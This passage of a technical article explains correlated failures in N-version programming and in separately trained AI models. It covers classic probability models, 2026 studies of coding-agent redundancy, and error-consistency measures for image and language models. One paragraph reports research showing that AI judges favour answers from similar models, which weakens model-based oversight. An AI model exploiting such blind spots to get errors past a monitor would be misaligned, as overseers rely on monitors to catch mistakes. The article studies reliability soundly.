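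Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. On half the occasions each coin shows tails with probability 0.4, and on the other half with probability 0.6. Overall, each coin shows tails half the time. Both show tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, which is more than the 0.25 expected if the results were independent, even though neither coin influences the other.

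The effect can be far larger in software, because most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the rest have θ = 0.

- One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025.
- Independence predicts 0.005² = 0.000025, a hundred times less. The variance, 0.002475, makes up the difference.

If one of these programs fails on an input, the input must be hard, so the other program fails on it with probability one half.

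Here, a two-out-of-three vote fails as often as a single program. On a hard input, at least two of the three programs fail with probability 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the vote's overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A fail-safe pair halves the probability of a dangerous failure, to 0.0025, because both programs have to fail.

The single failure rate does not reveal any of this. In each row below, one program fails with probability 0.005:

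| Share of inputs that are hard | θ on those inputs | Two programs both fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.000075 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.625% | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.0056 |

In the first row, the programs fail independently. In the last row, θ is above one half on the hard inputs, so the vote fails more often than a single program.

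Eckhardt and Lee prove that if θ never exceeds one half, a vote is on average at least as reliable as a single program. If θ exceeds one half on some inputs, adding more programs can eventually make the vote less reliable. In one of their hypothetical examples, the best number is seven. Even when no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and programs fail on average twice in ten thousand runs, they calculate that it takes seventeen programs to bring the vote's failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

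The 1986 data fit this account. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, well under half, and voting helped. On average, a pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while the square of the average failure rate is only 0.5 in a million. The variance term therefore accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

### Two methods with different weak points

The model assumes that both programs come from the same population of programmers. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in 1989. Let one team use method A and the other method B, say a different way of specifying the problem or a different algorithm. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). By the same reasoning as before, the two programs fail together with probability

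**P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)**

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two programs from different methods may fail together less often than independent ones.

In the example above, let method A have θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs and method B have θ = 0.5 on a different 1%. The programs never fail together, and the covariance is −0.000025. If the two sets of hard inputs are identical, the joint failure probability returns to 0.0025. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025, ten times the probability under independence. The overlap must shrink to a hundredth of A's hard inputs for the joint failure probability to match independence.

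Nevertheless, the probability that a mixed pair fails together is at most the average of the probabilities for a pair built by method A alone and a pair built by method B alone. This is because 2θ_Aθ_B is at most θ_A² + θ_B², since the difference between them is the square (θ_A − θ_B)². If one method is much worse than the other, though, two programs from the better method may still fail together less often than the mixed pair.

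Negative correlation does occur in real programs. Bishop describes a follow-up experiment on three programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults caused joint failures far more often than they would if the failures were independent, and others far less often. In the strongest negative cases, one program always gave a 1 when it failed and the other always gave a 0, so at least one of them was right on any given input. This effect was unplanned, but designers who deliberately use different methods hope to produce it.

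Both models are theorems about averages. They prove that separate development alone does not justify multiplying failure probabilities, and that using different methods can in principle do better than independence. They do not give the value of θ for any real input. Estimating it takes many programs for the same task, and even with 27 programs, a θ of zero cannot be distinguished from a θ of 1%. A project that builds three programs cannot estimate it. The averages also cover the whole population of programs that might have been written, whereas a railway or an airline operates one particular set. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs even when the population they come from has a large variance. The operator therefore has to measure how often its own programs fail together, which takes more testing the rarer those failures are.

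## Do programs written by different AI models fail independently?

Measuring how often programs fail together requires many versions of the same program, and for decades almost only researchers with student programmers could afford them. AI coding agents have made them cheap. A coding agent is a language model set up to read and edit files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had two agents build 34 chess programs in 17 programming languages. A first working version in a mainstream language typically cost an estimated $2 to $30.

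Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, built five versions of a drawing program with AI help in about 120 evening hours. He calls this a revival of N-version programming, which in his view engineers largely abandoned because of its cost. However, his versions do not vote, and they all build their screens from the same 23,000-line specification. He compares the versions to find gaps in the specification. For example, it did not cover what should happen when a user dragged a colour's saturation to zero, so two versions lost the chosen hue and two kept it. Most such gaps appeared as soon as there was a second version.

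The British software engineer Martyn Thomas warned on a system safety mailing list that different language models may share weaknesses, as programmers taught the same way do. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications. Three studies from June and July 2026 measured how often AI-written programs fail together.

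### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the launch interceptor program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers, but no advice on algorithms.

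The admission test of 200 cases, the million random inputs and the definition of a failure were the same as in 1986. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the admission test, 12 produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong results. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that the agents had no chance to repair rejected programs.

Of the 48 admitted programs, 27 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but the worst program distorts it by failing so often that it accounts for most of the expected coincidences. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31 (calculated from the paper's figures), while the observed number stays at 429. Within each language,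 Ron and colleagues observed 419 coincident failures, compared with 24 expected for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three points. The two circles differ only when the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, and they differ greatly when it is nearly flat. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

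Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity caused a smaller group of failures, where two ways of comparing angles are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision, much like the cosine mistake of 1986. The main mistake involved the circle conditions, which are hard but not ambiguous, since three points either fit in the circle or do not. Clearer wording might therefore not have prevented it.

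Failing programs often failed on exactly the same inputs, even when they were written in different languages or by different agent systems. This happened in 81 of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages. It also happened in 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex failed on any input.

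### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues then applied majority voting to all 17,296 possible sets of three programs. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, while sets of three averaged 131. Of the sets, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful even though the failures are correlated.

The average combines two very different effects. The paper does not list each program's failures, but the following reconstruction reproduces its averages, percentiles and counts of pairs:

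| Programs | Failures per million inputs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0 | none |
| 16 | 419 | all on the same 419 inputs |
| 1 | 970 | includes those 419 |
| 1 | 10,469 | includes those 419 |
| 1 | 434 | none |
| 2 | 10 | both on the same 10 inputs |

On this reconstruction, 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, almost certainly because of the circle mistake. A set of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18:

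- There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 ways to choose the third program from the rest, which makes 4,590 sets.
- There are 816 ways to choose all three from the 18.

Together, these are 5,406 of the 17,296 sets. Each fails 419 times, so they alone contribute 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or about 131, to the average, which accounts for all of the reported figure.

The average program had 387 failures, 157 from the shared mistake and 230 from all other mistakes. Voting reduced the failures from the shared mistake by only a sixth, to 131, but reduced the rest to about 0.03.

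This also explains why voting helped much less than in 1986, when it reduced failures about nineteenfold. On each of the 419 inputs, 37.5% of the programs fail. Because this is less than half, voting still helps, but only slightly. In 1986, most coincident failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs.

Testing before admission would rarely have caught the mistake, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Comparing the programs' outputs during operation would have been more effective. In the 4,590 sets with exactly two faulty members, the third program gives the right result, so its output differs from the other two. A train that stopped whenever the outputs differed would be in danger only with the 816 sets in which all three programs share the mistake, about 5% of all sets.

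### Twelve models and 224 problems

One shared geometric mistake might be specific to one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Three kinds of prompt asked each model for a solution directly, for step-by-step reasoning first, or for an unconventional approach. Five attempts at every combination produced 900 programs per problem. Nogueira and colleagues discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

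To measure whether two programs fail together more often than chance predicts, they count the failures of each. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and the failures fall at random, the expected number of shared failures is

**F₁ × F₂ / T**

Suppose one program fails 4 of 10 tests and another fails 5. They would share 2 failures on average if their failures were independent. If they share 4, the excess is 2. Nogueira and colleagues divide this excess by the standard deviation of the overlap, here 0.82, to get a score of about 2.4. A score of zero would indicate independence. Because the calculation accounts for how many tests each program fails, two programs do not score highly just because both fail often.

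The average score was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score rose to 3.39 and the share of pairs to about 72%. Part of the increase in the score comes from the larger number of tests. For the same degree of overlap, the score grows with the square root of T − 1, where T is the number of tests, and each problem had 10 ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases on average. That difference alone would raise a score of 2.04 to about 3, so the evidence that failures overlap more on edge cases is weaker than it appears from the two scores.

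The formula treats all tests as equally difficult, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the excess overlap therefore comes from hard tests rather than from a specific mistake that two models share. The distinction matters for explaining the failures, but a vote fails in either case.

They measured the effect on voting by a strict rule, under which a program or a set of programs is reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Since such small gains could simply mean that there was little left to improve, they also calculated **redundancy effectiveness**:

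**(reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of one program)**

A redundancy effectiveness of 1 means that voting achieved all the gain that independence would allow, and 0 means that it achieved none. Suppose that three programs each fail one of ten tests, so none of them is reliable by this rule. If failures were independent, the vote would fail a given test with probability 0.028 and pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75, so the possible gain is 0.75. If the vote passed every test in 30% of many such sets, redundancy effectiveness would be 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.4.

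Nogueira and colleagues found an effectiveness of 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so in both cases the gain was less than half of what independent failures would give.

### The effects of model, language and prompt

The choice of models mattered most. The table gives redundancy effectiveness for programs that share a model, language or prompt and for programs that differ in it:

| What the programs share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, different | Five programs, same | Five programs, different |
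|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Asking one model repeatedly for the same program yields about a quarter of the gain that independent failures would give, and asking it to be unconventional hardly helps. Sets from a single model had slightly higher absolute reliability because strong models passed the admission test more often and so contributed more of those sets.

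Some combinations did much better than the average. Programs by GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any two models, and sets of five programs from these models reached an effectiveness of 0.69. Voting among five programs from two weak models, Ministral-3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, reduced reliability. The most reliable combination, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.97, below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the best single model before using several versions, which requires tests good enough to identify that model.

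Other work on generated code also indicates that models differ but still share errors. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that a small model often writes the same wrong program several times, but that different models do not typically share these repeated errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) warns that voting can still favour a common error over the correct program, even when the programs come from different models. Adding a second model helps much more with errors specific to the first model than with errors that the problem itself makes likely.

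*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) compared ten models with up to 16 billion parameters on writing and repairing code. Picking a correct answer whenever any model produced one would have solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. Choosing the answers most similar to the rest amplified common mistakes, which the paper calls a "popularity trap", while keeping a varied selection captured up to 95% of the possible gain. A voter in a running system has to deliver one result immediately, so it can't test several candidates and discard the wrong ones as a developer can.

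Programs written by different models also share security flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared small automation tools that three models wrote in response to identical requests. Only three of the vulnerabilities found were unique to one model. Every email program, for example, allowed an attacker to inject text into its templates. A vote among such programs would offer little protection, because the same malicious input could affect them all.

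Nogueira and colleagues also examined roughly 650 partly correct programs to find the underlying faults. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same defect, which was that they determined the layout of a grid from overall quantities such as its size instead of from where the values lay. Nogueira and colleagues regard this variety in failure patterns as an illusion of diversity. That is right for finding and repairing faults, but the variety can still help a voter, because programs with the same defect do not outvote a correct one if they fail on different inputs.

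### Two yardsticks

Ron and colleagues emphasise that voting is useful, while Nogueira and colleagues emphasise its limits, but the two studies used different tasks and different standards for admitting programs. Ron and colleagues had models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 write programs to a single specification, and admitted programs after a test of 200 cases. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, admitted programs after three tests, and chose problems of moderate difficulty so that there would be failures to compare.

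They also measure success differently. Ron and colleagues count failed inputs, so a set of three that fails 419 times instead of 10,469 is an improvement. Under the rule that a program must pass every test, both results are classed as unreliable. Ron and colleagues also compare the vote with a single program, whereas redundancy effectiveness compares it with the result expected if the programs failed independently.

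The reconstruction above allows the launch interceptor programs to be scored by the stricter rule, a comparison that neither paper makes. Of the single programs, 56.3% passed all million inputs, and of the sets of three, 68.5% did. If the programs had failed independently at their own rates, about 89.3% of the sets would have passed. Voting therefore gained 12.2 percentage points of a possible 33.0, a redundancy effectiveness of about 0.37, slightly below Nogueira and colleagues' 0.43. The same vote removed two thirds of all failed inputs. The studies thus agree closely on how much correlation reduces the benefit of voting, and their conclusions differ mainly because they use different measures of that benefit.

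For a safety case, the comparison with independence matters more. At 387 failures per million for a single program, a two-out-of-three vote would fail about 0.45 times per million if failures were independent. The observed average was 131, nearly 300 times as many.

### Pairing AI-written with human-written programs

If models share mistakes, a model's program might be better paired with a human-written one. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this on three old contest problems for which people had submitted thousands of programs before language models could write code. They added programs from 14 models and formed pairs that fail only when both programs fail. They then measured the factor by which a pair reduces the average failure probability.

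In one problem, the program receives two limits and finds the longest number sequence of a certain kind that starts between them. When single programs failed once in 10,000 tests on average, pairs of human-written programs reduced failures by a factor of 168, pairs of AI-written programs by 3,345, and mixed pairs by 6,342. If the failures were independent, the factor would be 10,000. On a second problem, where single programs failed once in 100,000 tests, the factors were 212 for human-written pairs, 119 for AI-written pairs and 407 for mixed pairs, compared with 100,000 for independent failures.

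The first problem shows how human and AI weaknesses can differ. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human-written programs failed about 43% of the time, while those from commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time. In exactly 3,725 tests, the first limit is larger than the second, which suggests that many people assumed the smaller number would come first. The models may have avoided this mistake because the problem has been public for decades and their training data probably included solutions. If so, the advantage might not carry over to a new specification.

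On the third problem, the human-written programs did well, but most AI-written programs failed nearly every test, apparently because of details such as the output format.

The order of the factors is more reliable than their size. Almeida and colleagues reached low failure probabilities by removing the worst programs from each collection until the average was low enough. Most of the remaining programs passed every test, so a few leftover faults determined the result. In one comparison, mixed pairs appeared to reduce failures by a factor of 2.9 million, where independence would give 100,000. Almeida and colleagues describe this result as an anomaly. Mixed pairs did best in most comparisons, but one program in each pair still has the full cost of human programming.

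## Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Separately trained models share many of their mistakes, though fewer than copies of one model do. In tests on images and exam questions, two models fail on the same input much more often than they would if their errors were independent. The overlap depends on how different their training was. It may also depend on how accurate the models are, but researchers disagree about that.

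### How models come to share errors

Shared errors often start in the data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and many image models learn from the same few public sets of photographs. A gap in those photographs, such as too few snow scenes, affects every model that learns from them. Models also learn labelling errors that follow a pattern. If labellers consistently marked crouching track workers as equipment, each model learns to do so too. Random labelling errors matter less because they contain no pattern to learn.

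Developers also usually adapt a pretrained base, a model already trained on a large general dataset, using a smaller set of examples. Two products from different companies may therefore share a base, and both will tend to confuse inputs that the base cannot tell apart.

Models can also come to share mistakes through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model picks up the old one's errors along with its knowledge. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation, shared data and shared alignment procedures (later training that adjusts a model's answers to what people want) as reasons models from different developers may fail together. It cites earlier work in which distilled models kept recognisable traces of the models whose outputs they were trained on.

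The training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, can lead separately trained models to learn the same shortcut. A model that only has to name the object in a picture may use any clue that usually appears with that object, such as the rails under a train. A second model trained with the same objective on similar pictures will probably learn to use the same clue.

Some inputs are hard or ambiguous for every model, however it was built. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen language models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. All fifteen failed the same five questions. One concerned an official resolution whose text was missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and another depended on a point that legal scholars dispute.

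In a physical system, the models may also share a camera or the software that crops and compresses its pictures, so glare or a scaling error reaches all of them, however they were trained. Inputs crafted to mislead one model often mislead others too, because models trained on similar data rely on similar cues. A vote alone is therefore a weak defence against deliberate attack.

### Measuring shared errors

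The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. It says little about shared errors, because good models agree mostly by being right. Suppose that a test has 10,000 questions with five options each, and compare three pairs of models:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Both right | 3,600 | 8,100 | 8,500 |
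| Only one right | 4,800 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 400 | 90 | 125 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1,200 | 10 | 375 |
| **Raw agreement** | 40% | 82% | 86% |
| **Agreement when both err** | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| **Share on which both fail** | 16% | 1% | 5% |
| **Error consistency** | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

Raw agreement is twice as high in pair B as in pair A, although the models within each pair fail independently. Pairs B and C have similar raw agreement, although the models in pair C fail together five times as often as those in pair B.

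Error consistency corrects for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare how often two models have the same result, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, with how often this would happen by chance:

**κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected share is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For pair C, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The observed share is 0.90, so κ (kappa) is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A κ of 0 means the overlap is what independence predicts, and a κ of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same inputs.

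A voter compares answers, but error consistency ignores which wrong answer each model gives. Agreement when both err measures how often those wrong answers match. With five options, two models that guess among the four wrong ones match 25% of the time. The models in pair B seldom fail together, but when they do, they nearly always give the same wrong answer, which comparing their outputs can't detect. In pair C, comparing outputs detects three quarters of the joint failures.

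For a safety engineer, the most direct measure is the share of inputs on which both fail. If both models fail with probability q, rearranging the formula for κ gives

**P(both fail) = q² + κq(1 − q)**

The first term is the result under independence, and the second corresponds to the variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Dividing by q gives the probability that one model fails when the other has failed, q + κ(1 − q), which is close to κ when failures are rare. Error consistency therefore has the same role for a pair of models as β has for a hot standby. A κ of 0.44 would limit the benefit of a second model to a factor of about 2.3, however accurate both are. But κ has to be measured on inputs like those the system will receive, because a value from difficult test pictures may not hold for rare failures in service.

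### Image models

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image networks with each other and with people. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The test pictures were deliberately unusual: line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and both people and networks sorted the objects into sixteen categories.

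In all three tests, the networks' errors were more alike than people's errors. On the pictures with mixed shape and texture, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.33. ResNet-50, a standard network, scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system. The highest value in the study, 0.79, was between two networks with different wiring and very different depths (18 and 121 layers), so changing the architecture had not made the networks fail differently.

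Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, examined which differences in training lead models to make different mistakes. They collected 82 models and, for the main comparison, kept those with between 74% and 78% accuracy on ImageNet to limit the effect of differences in accuracy. For pairs of models, they counted the images that exactly one of the two classified correctly. The table compares five models with a ResNet-50 that is 76.5% accurate. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's accuracies and counts.

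| Second model | Main difference from the first | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random starting values | 8.5% | 19% | 0.76 |
| SimCLR | training objective | 12.8% | 18% | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 14.7% | 17% | 0.60 |
| CLIP-S | data and objective | 16.9% | 15% | 0.54 |
| ALIGN | data and objective | 23.0% | 13% | 0.37 |

If the models failed independently, both would be wrong on about 6% of the pictures. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting values, are both wrong on 19%, so they share most of their errors. CLIP-S and ALIGN differ more because they learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, instead of learning ImageNet's categories from labelled examples. Even so, ResNet-50 and ALIGN are both wrong twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

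More training data did not by itself make a model's errors more distinct. A network trained in the usual way on a larger version of ImageNet had an error consistency of 0.65 with ResNet-50, no lower than SimCLR's. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the models with the most distinct errors tend to differ in both data and objective. CLIP-S did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects but worse on nature. Combining the outputs of ResNet-50 and ALIGN according to their confidence gave an accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50s.

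Both studies are old for this field, and newer work on error consistency focuses more on people and statistics than on pairs of models. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses distorted pictures to test models trained on web-scale data, found error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Modern image models and people therefore still often make mistakes on different pictures.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed a 2021 comparison of models with people and added confidence intervals. People still resembled each other more than models resembled them, but the intervals of models ranked next to each other overlapped, so the ranking was unreliable. The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the most diverse pair of models. With 160 pictures, the number in two of the 2020 tests, two independent models can reach an error consistency of about 0.15 by chance. That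 many pictures are enough to show that networks with an error consistency of 0.7 share errors, but too few to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7.

### Language models

Researchers have far more data on language models, because public leaderboards (rankings on standard tests) record the answers of hundreds of models to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two leaderboards. On Stanford University's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

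Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Models from different companies can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. Pairing them for redundancy would probably add little protection, even though they come from separate suppliers.

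However, comparing models' agreement with random choice can overstate how much they have in common, because test writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Suppose there are three wrong options, and 80% of the models that fail choose one of them while 10% choose each of the others. Two failing models with nothing else in common then choose the same wrong option with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, about the rate Kim and colleagues found on Helm.

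Kuai and colleagues developed two measures that allow for this. For the first, they estimate how hard a question is for a pair of models from the share of the other models that fail on it. They then count how many more failures the pair shares than expected at that difficulty, giving more weight to easy questions. For the second, they take the questions that both models get wrong and compare how often the pair chooses the same wrong option with how often it would be expected to, given each option's popularity. Among 18 models from six families, they still found statistically significant dependence, so hard questions and tempting options do not explain all shared errors.

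These corrections are useful for finding hidden links between models, but they can understate the danger to a voting system. If all eighteen models learned the same falsehood from the web, they would all fail on a question about it. The method would classify that question as hard, but a voter would still output the wrong answer.

The most recent evidence comes from Manrique and colleagues (October 2026), who tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper does not explain how they calculated this, so it is unclear how far the figure exceeds chance. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would score 33% if the figure measures how often pairs of failing models agree, but 67% if it measures the average share of failing models that chose the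 most popular wrong option.

A majority vote of all fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The average model scored 74.6%, and the vote did better than eleven of the fifteen. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That is true for a user who already knows which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If models with the same average score had failed independently, the vote would have been right on about 98%, so the actual vote achieved roughly 40% of the possible gain over the average model.

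Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by raw agreement and found that the strongest formed a cluster regardless of their maker. They read this as a sign that models give the same answers more because of shared competence than shared training. However, the models' accuracies alone would produce much of that cluster. If the models failed independently and guessed when wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 would still agree on about 79% of the questions, while the two weakest models would agree on about 40%.

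Outside multiple-choice tests, the correct answer can be uncertain, which makes errors look more alike than they are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If error is measured as the gap between forecast and outcome, luck contributes to this figure. Two forecasters who correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have identical errors on every toss, although neither has made a mistake. Luck affects human forecasters too, so the models' higher correlation still suggests that they forecast in similar ways, but the 0.77 does not measure shared mistakes alone.

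Shared errors also weaken a monitor that is itself a model. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. The judges favored models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). In a hot standby, such a judge would have low detection coverage for the errors it would make itself.

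### Do better models share more errors?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models more often give the same wrong answer when they err, even if they come from different companies. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimate from the study's regression is about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raises the figure only from about 40% to 45%.

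Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own measure, CAPA, which has the same form as error consistency but uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. Suppose a question has four options, and two models both give 0.7 to the right one and 0.3 to the same wrong one. They would pick the same option with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Independent models with that accuracy would do so with probability 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, so CAPA is (0.58 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.125. If the models favour different wrong options, CAPA falls to about −0.06, but error consistency would miss this difference.

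They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Part of their data comes from the Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

One possible reason is that stronger models learn human mistakes along with human knowledge. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 language models on logic problems and found that stronger models' errors more often matched known human fallacies. The correlation was moderate (0.36), and the paper mentions flawed human reasoning in the training data and similar final training as possible causes.

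By contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that among AI-written programs, the strongest models had the most distinct failures, although programs from the same strong model still failed alike. On their score, where zero indicates independence, pairs of different models averaged between 0.80 (GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 2.40 (two weaker models).

The studies count different things, but this cannot be the main explanation. Kim and colleagues check whether two wrong answers match, whereas Nogueira and colleagues check only whether two programs fail the same test. However, Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, including error consistency, which also does not depend on what the wrong answers are.

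A more promising explanation is that the studies differ in which models they compare. Suppose that one program fails five of ten tests and a better program fails only one of those five. The pair scores just 1.0, even though the weaker program shares every failure of the better one. Two programs that fail the same five tests score 3.0. A strong model whose programs fail few tests will therefore tend to score low against weaker models, even if they share all its failures. Nogueira and colleagues compare each model with all the others, so the strongest model is compared only with weaker ones, while Goel and colleagues compare models of similar accuracy. Both findings could then be correct. How much of the conflict this explains depends on how many tests each model's faulty programs fail.

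The studies also treat difficulty differently. Nogueira and colleagues compare failures within one programming problem at a time, while the leaderboard studies pool thousands of questions, so questions that are hard for all good models raise the similarity between those models. Goel and colleagues checked for this and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty explains only a small part of the similarity.

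Errors in the answer key could matter more. Even after several rounds of expert review, the Colombian benchmark contained a question with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". When the key is wrong, two good models both give the correct answer, and the test records a shared mistake. If 2% of the keys on a five-option test are wrong and models otherwise fail independently, two models that each know the answer to 60% of the questions will agree on about 27% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that know 90%, the figure is about 65%, because they make so few real errors that faulty questions account for most of these cases. Error consistency also rises, from 0.02 for the first pair to 0.14 for the second. Some of the reported convergence may therefore come from errors in the tests. Rechecking the questions where the best models agree with each other but not with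 the key would show how much.

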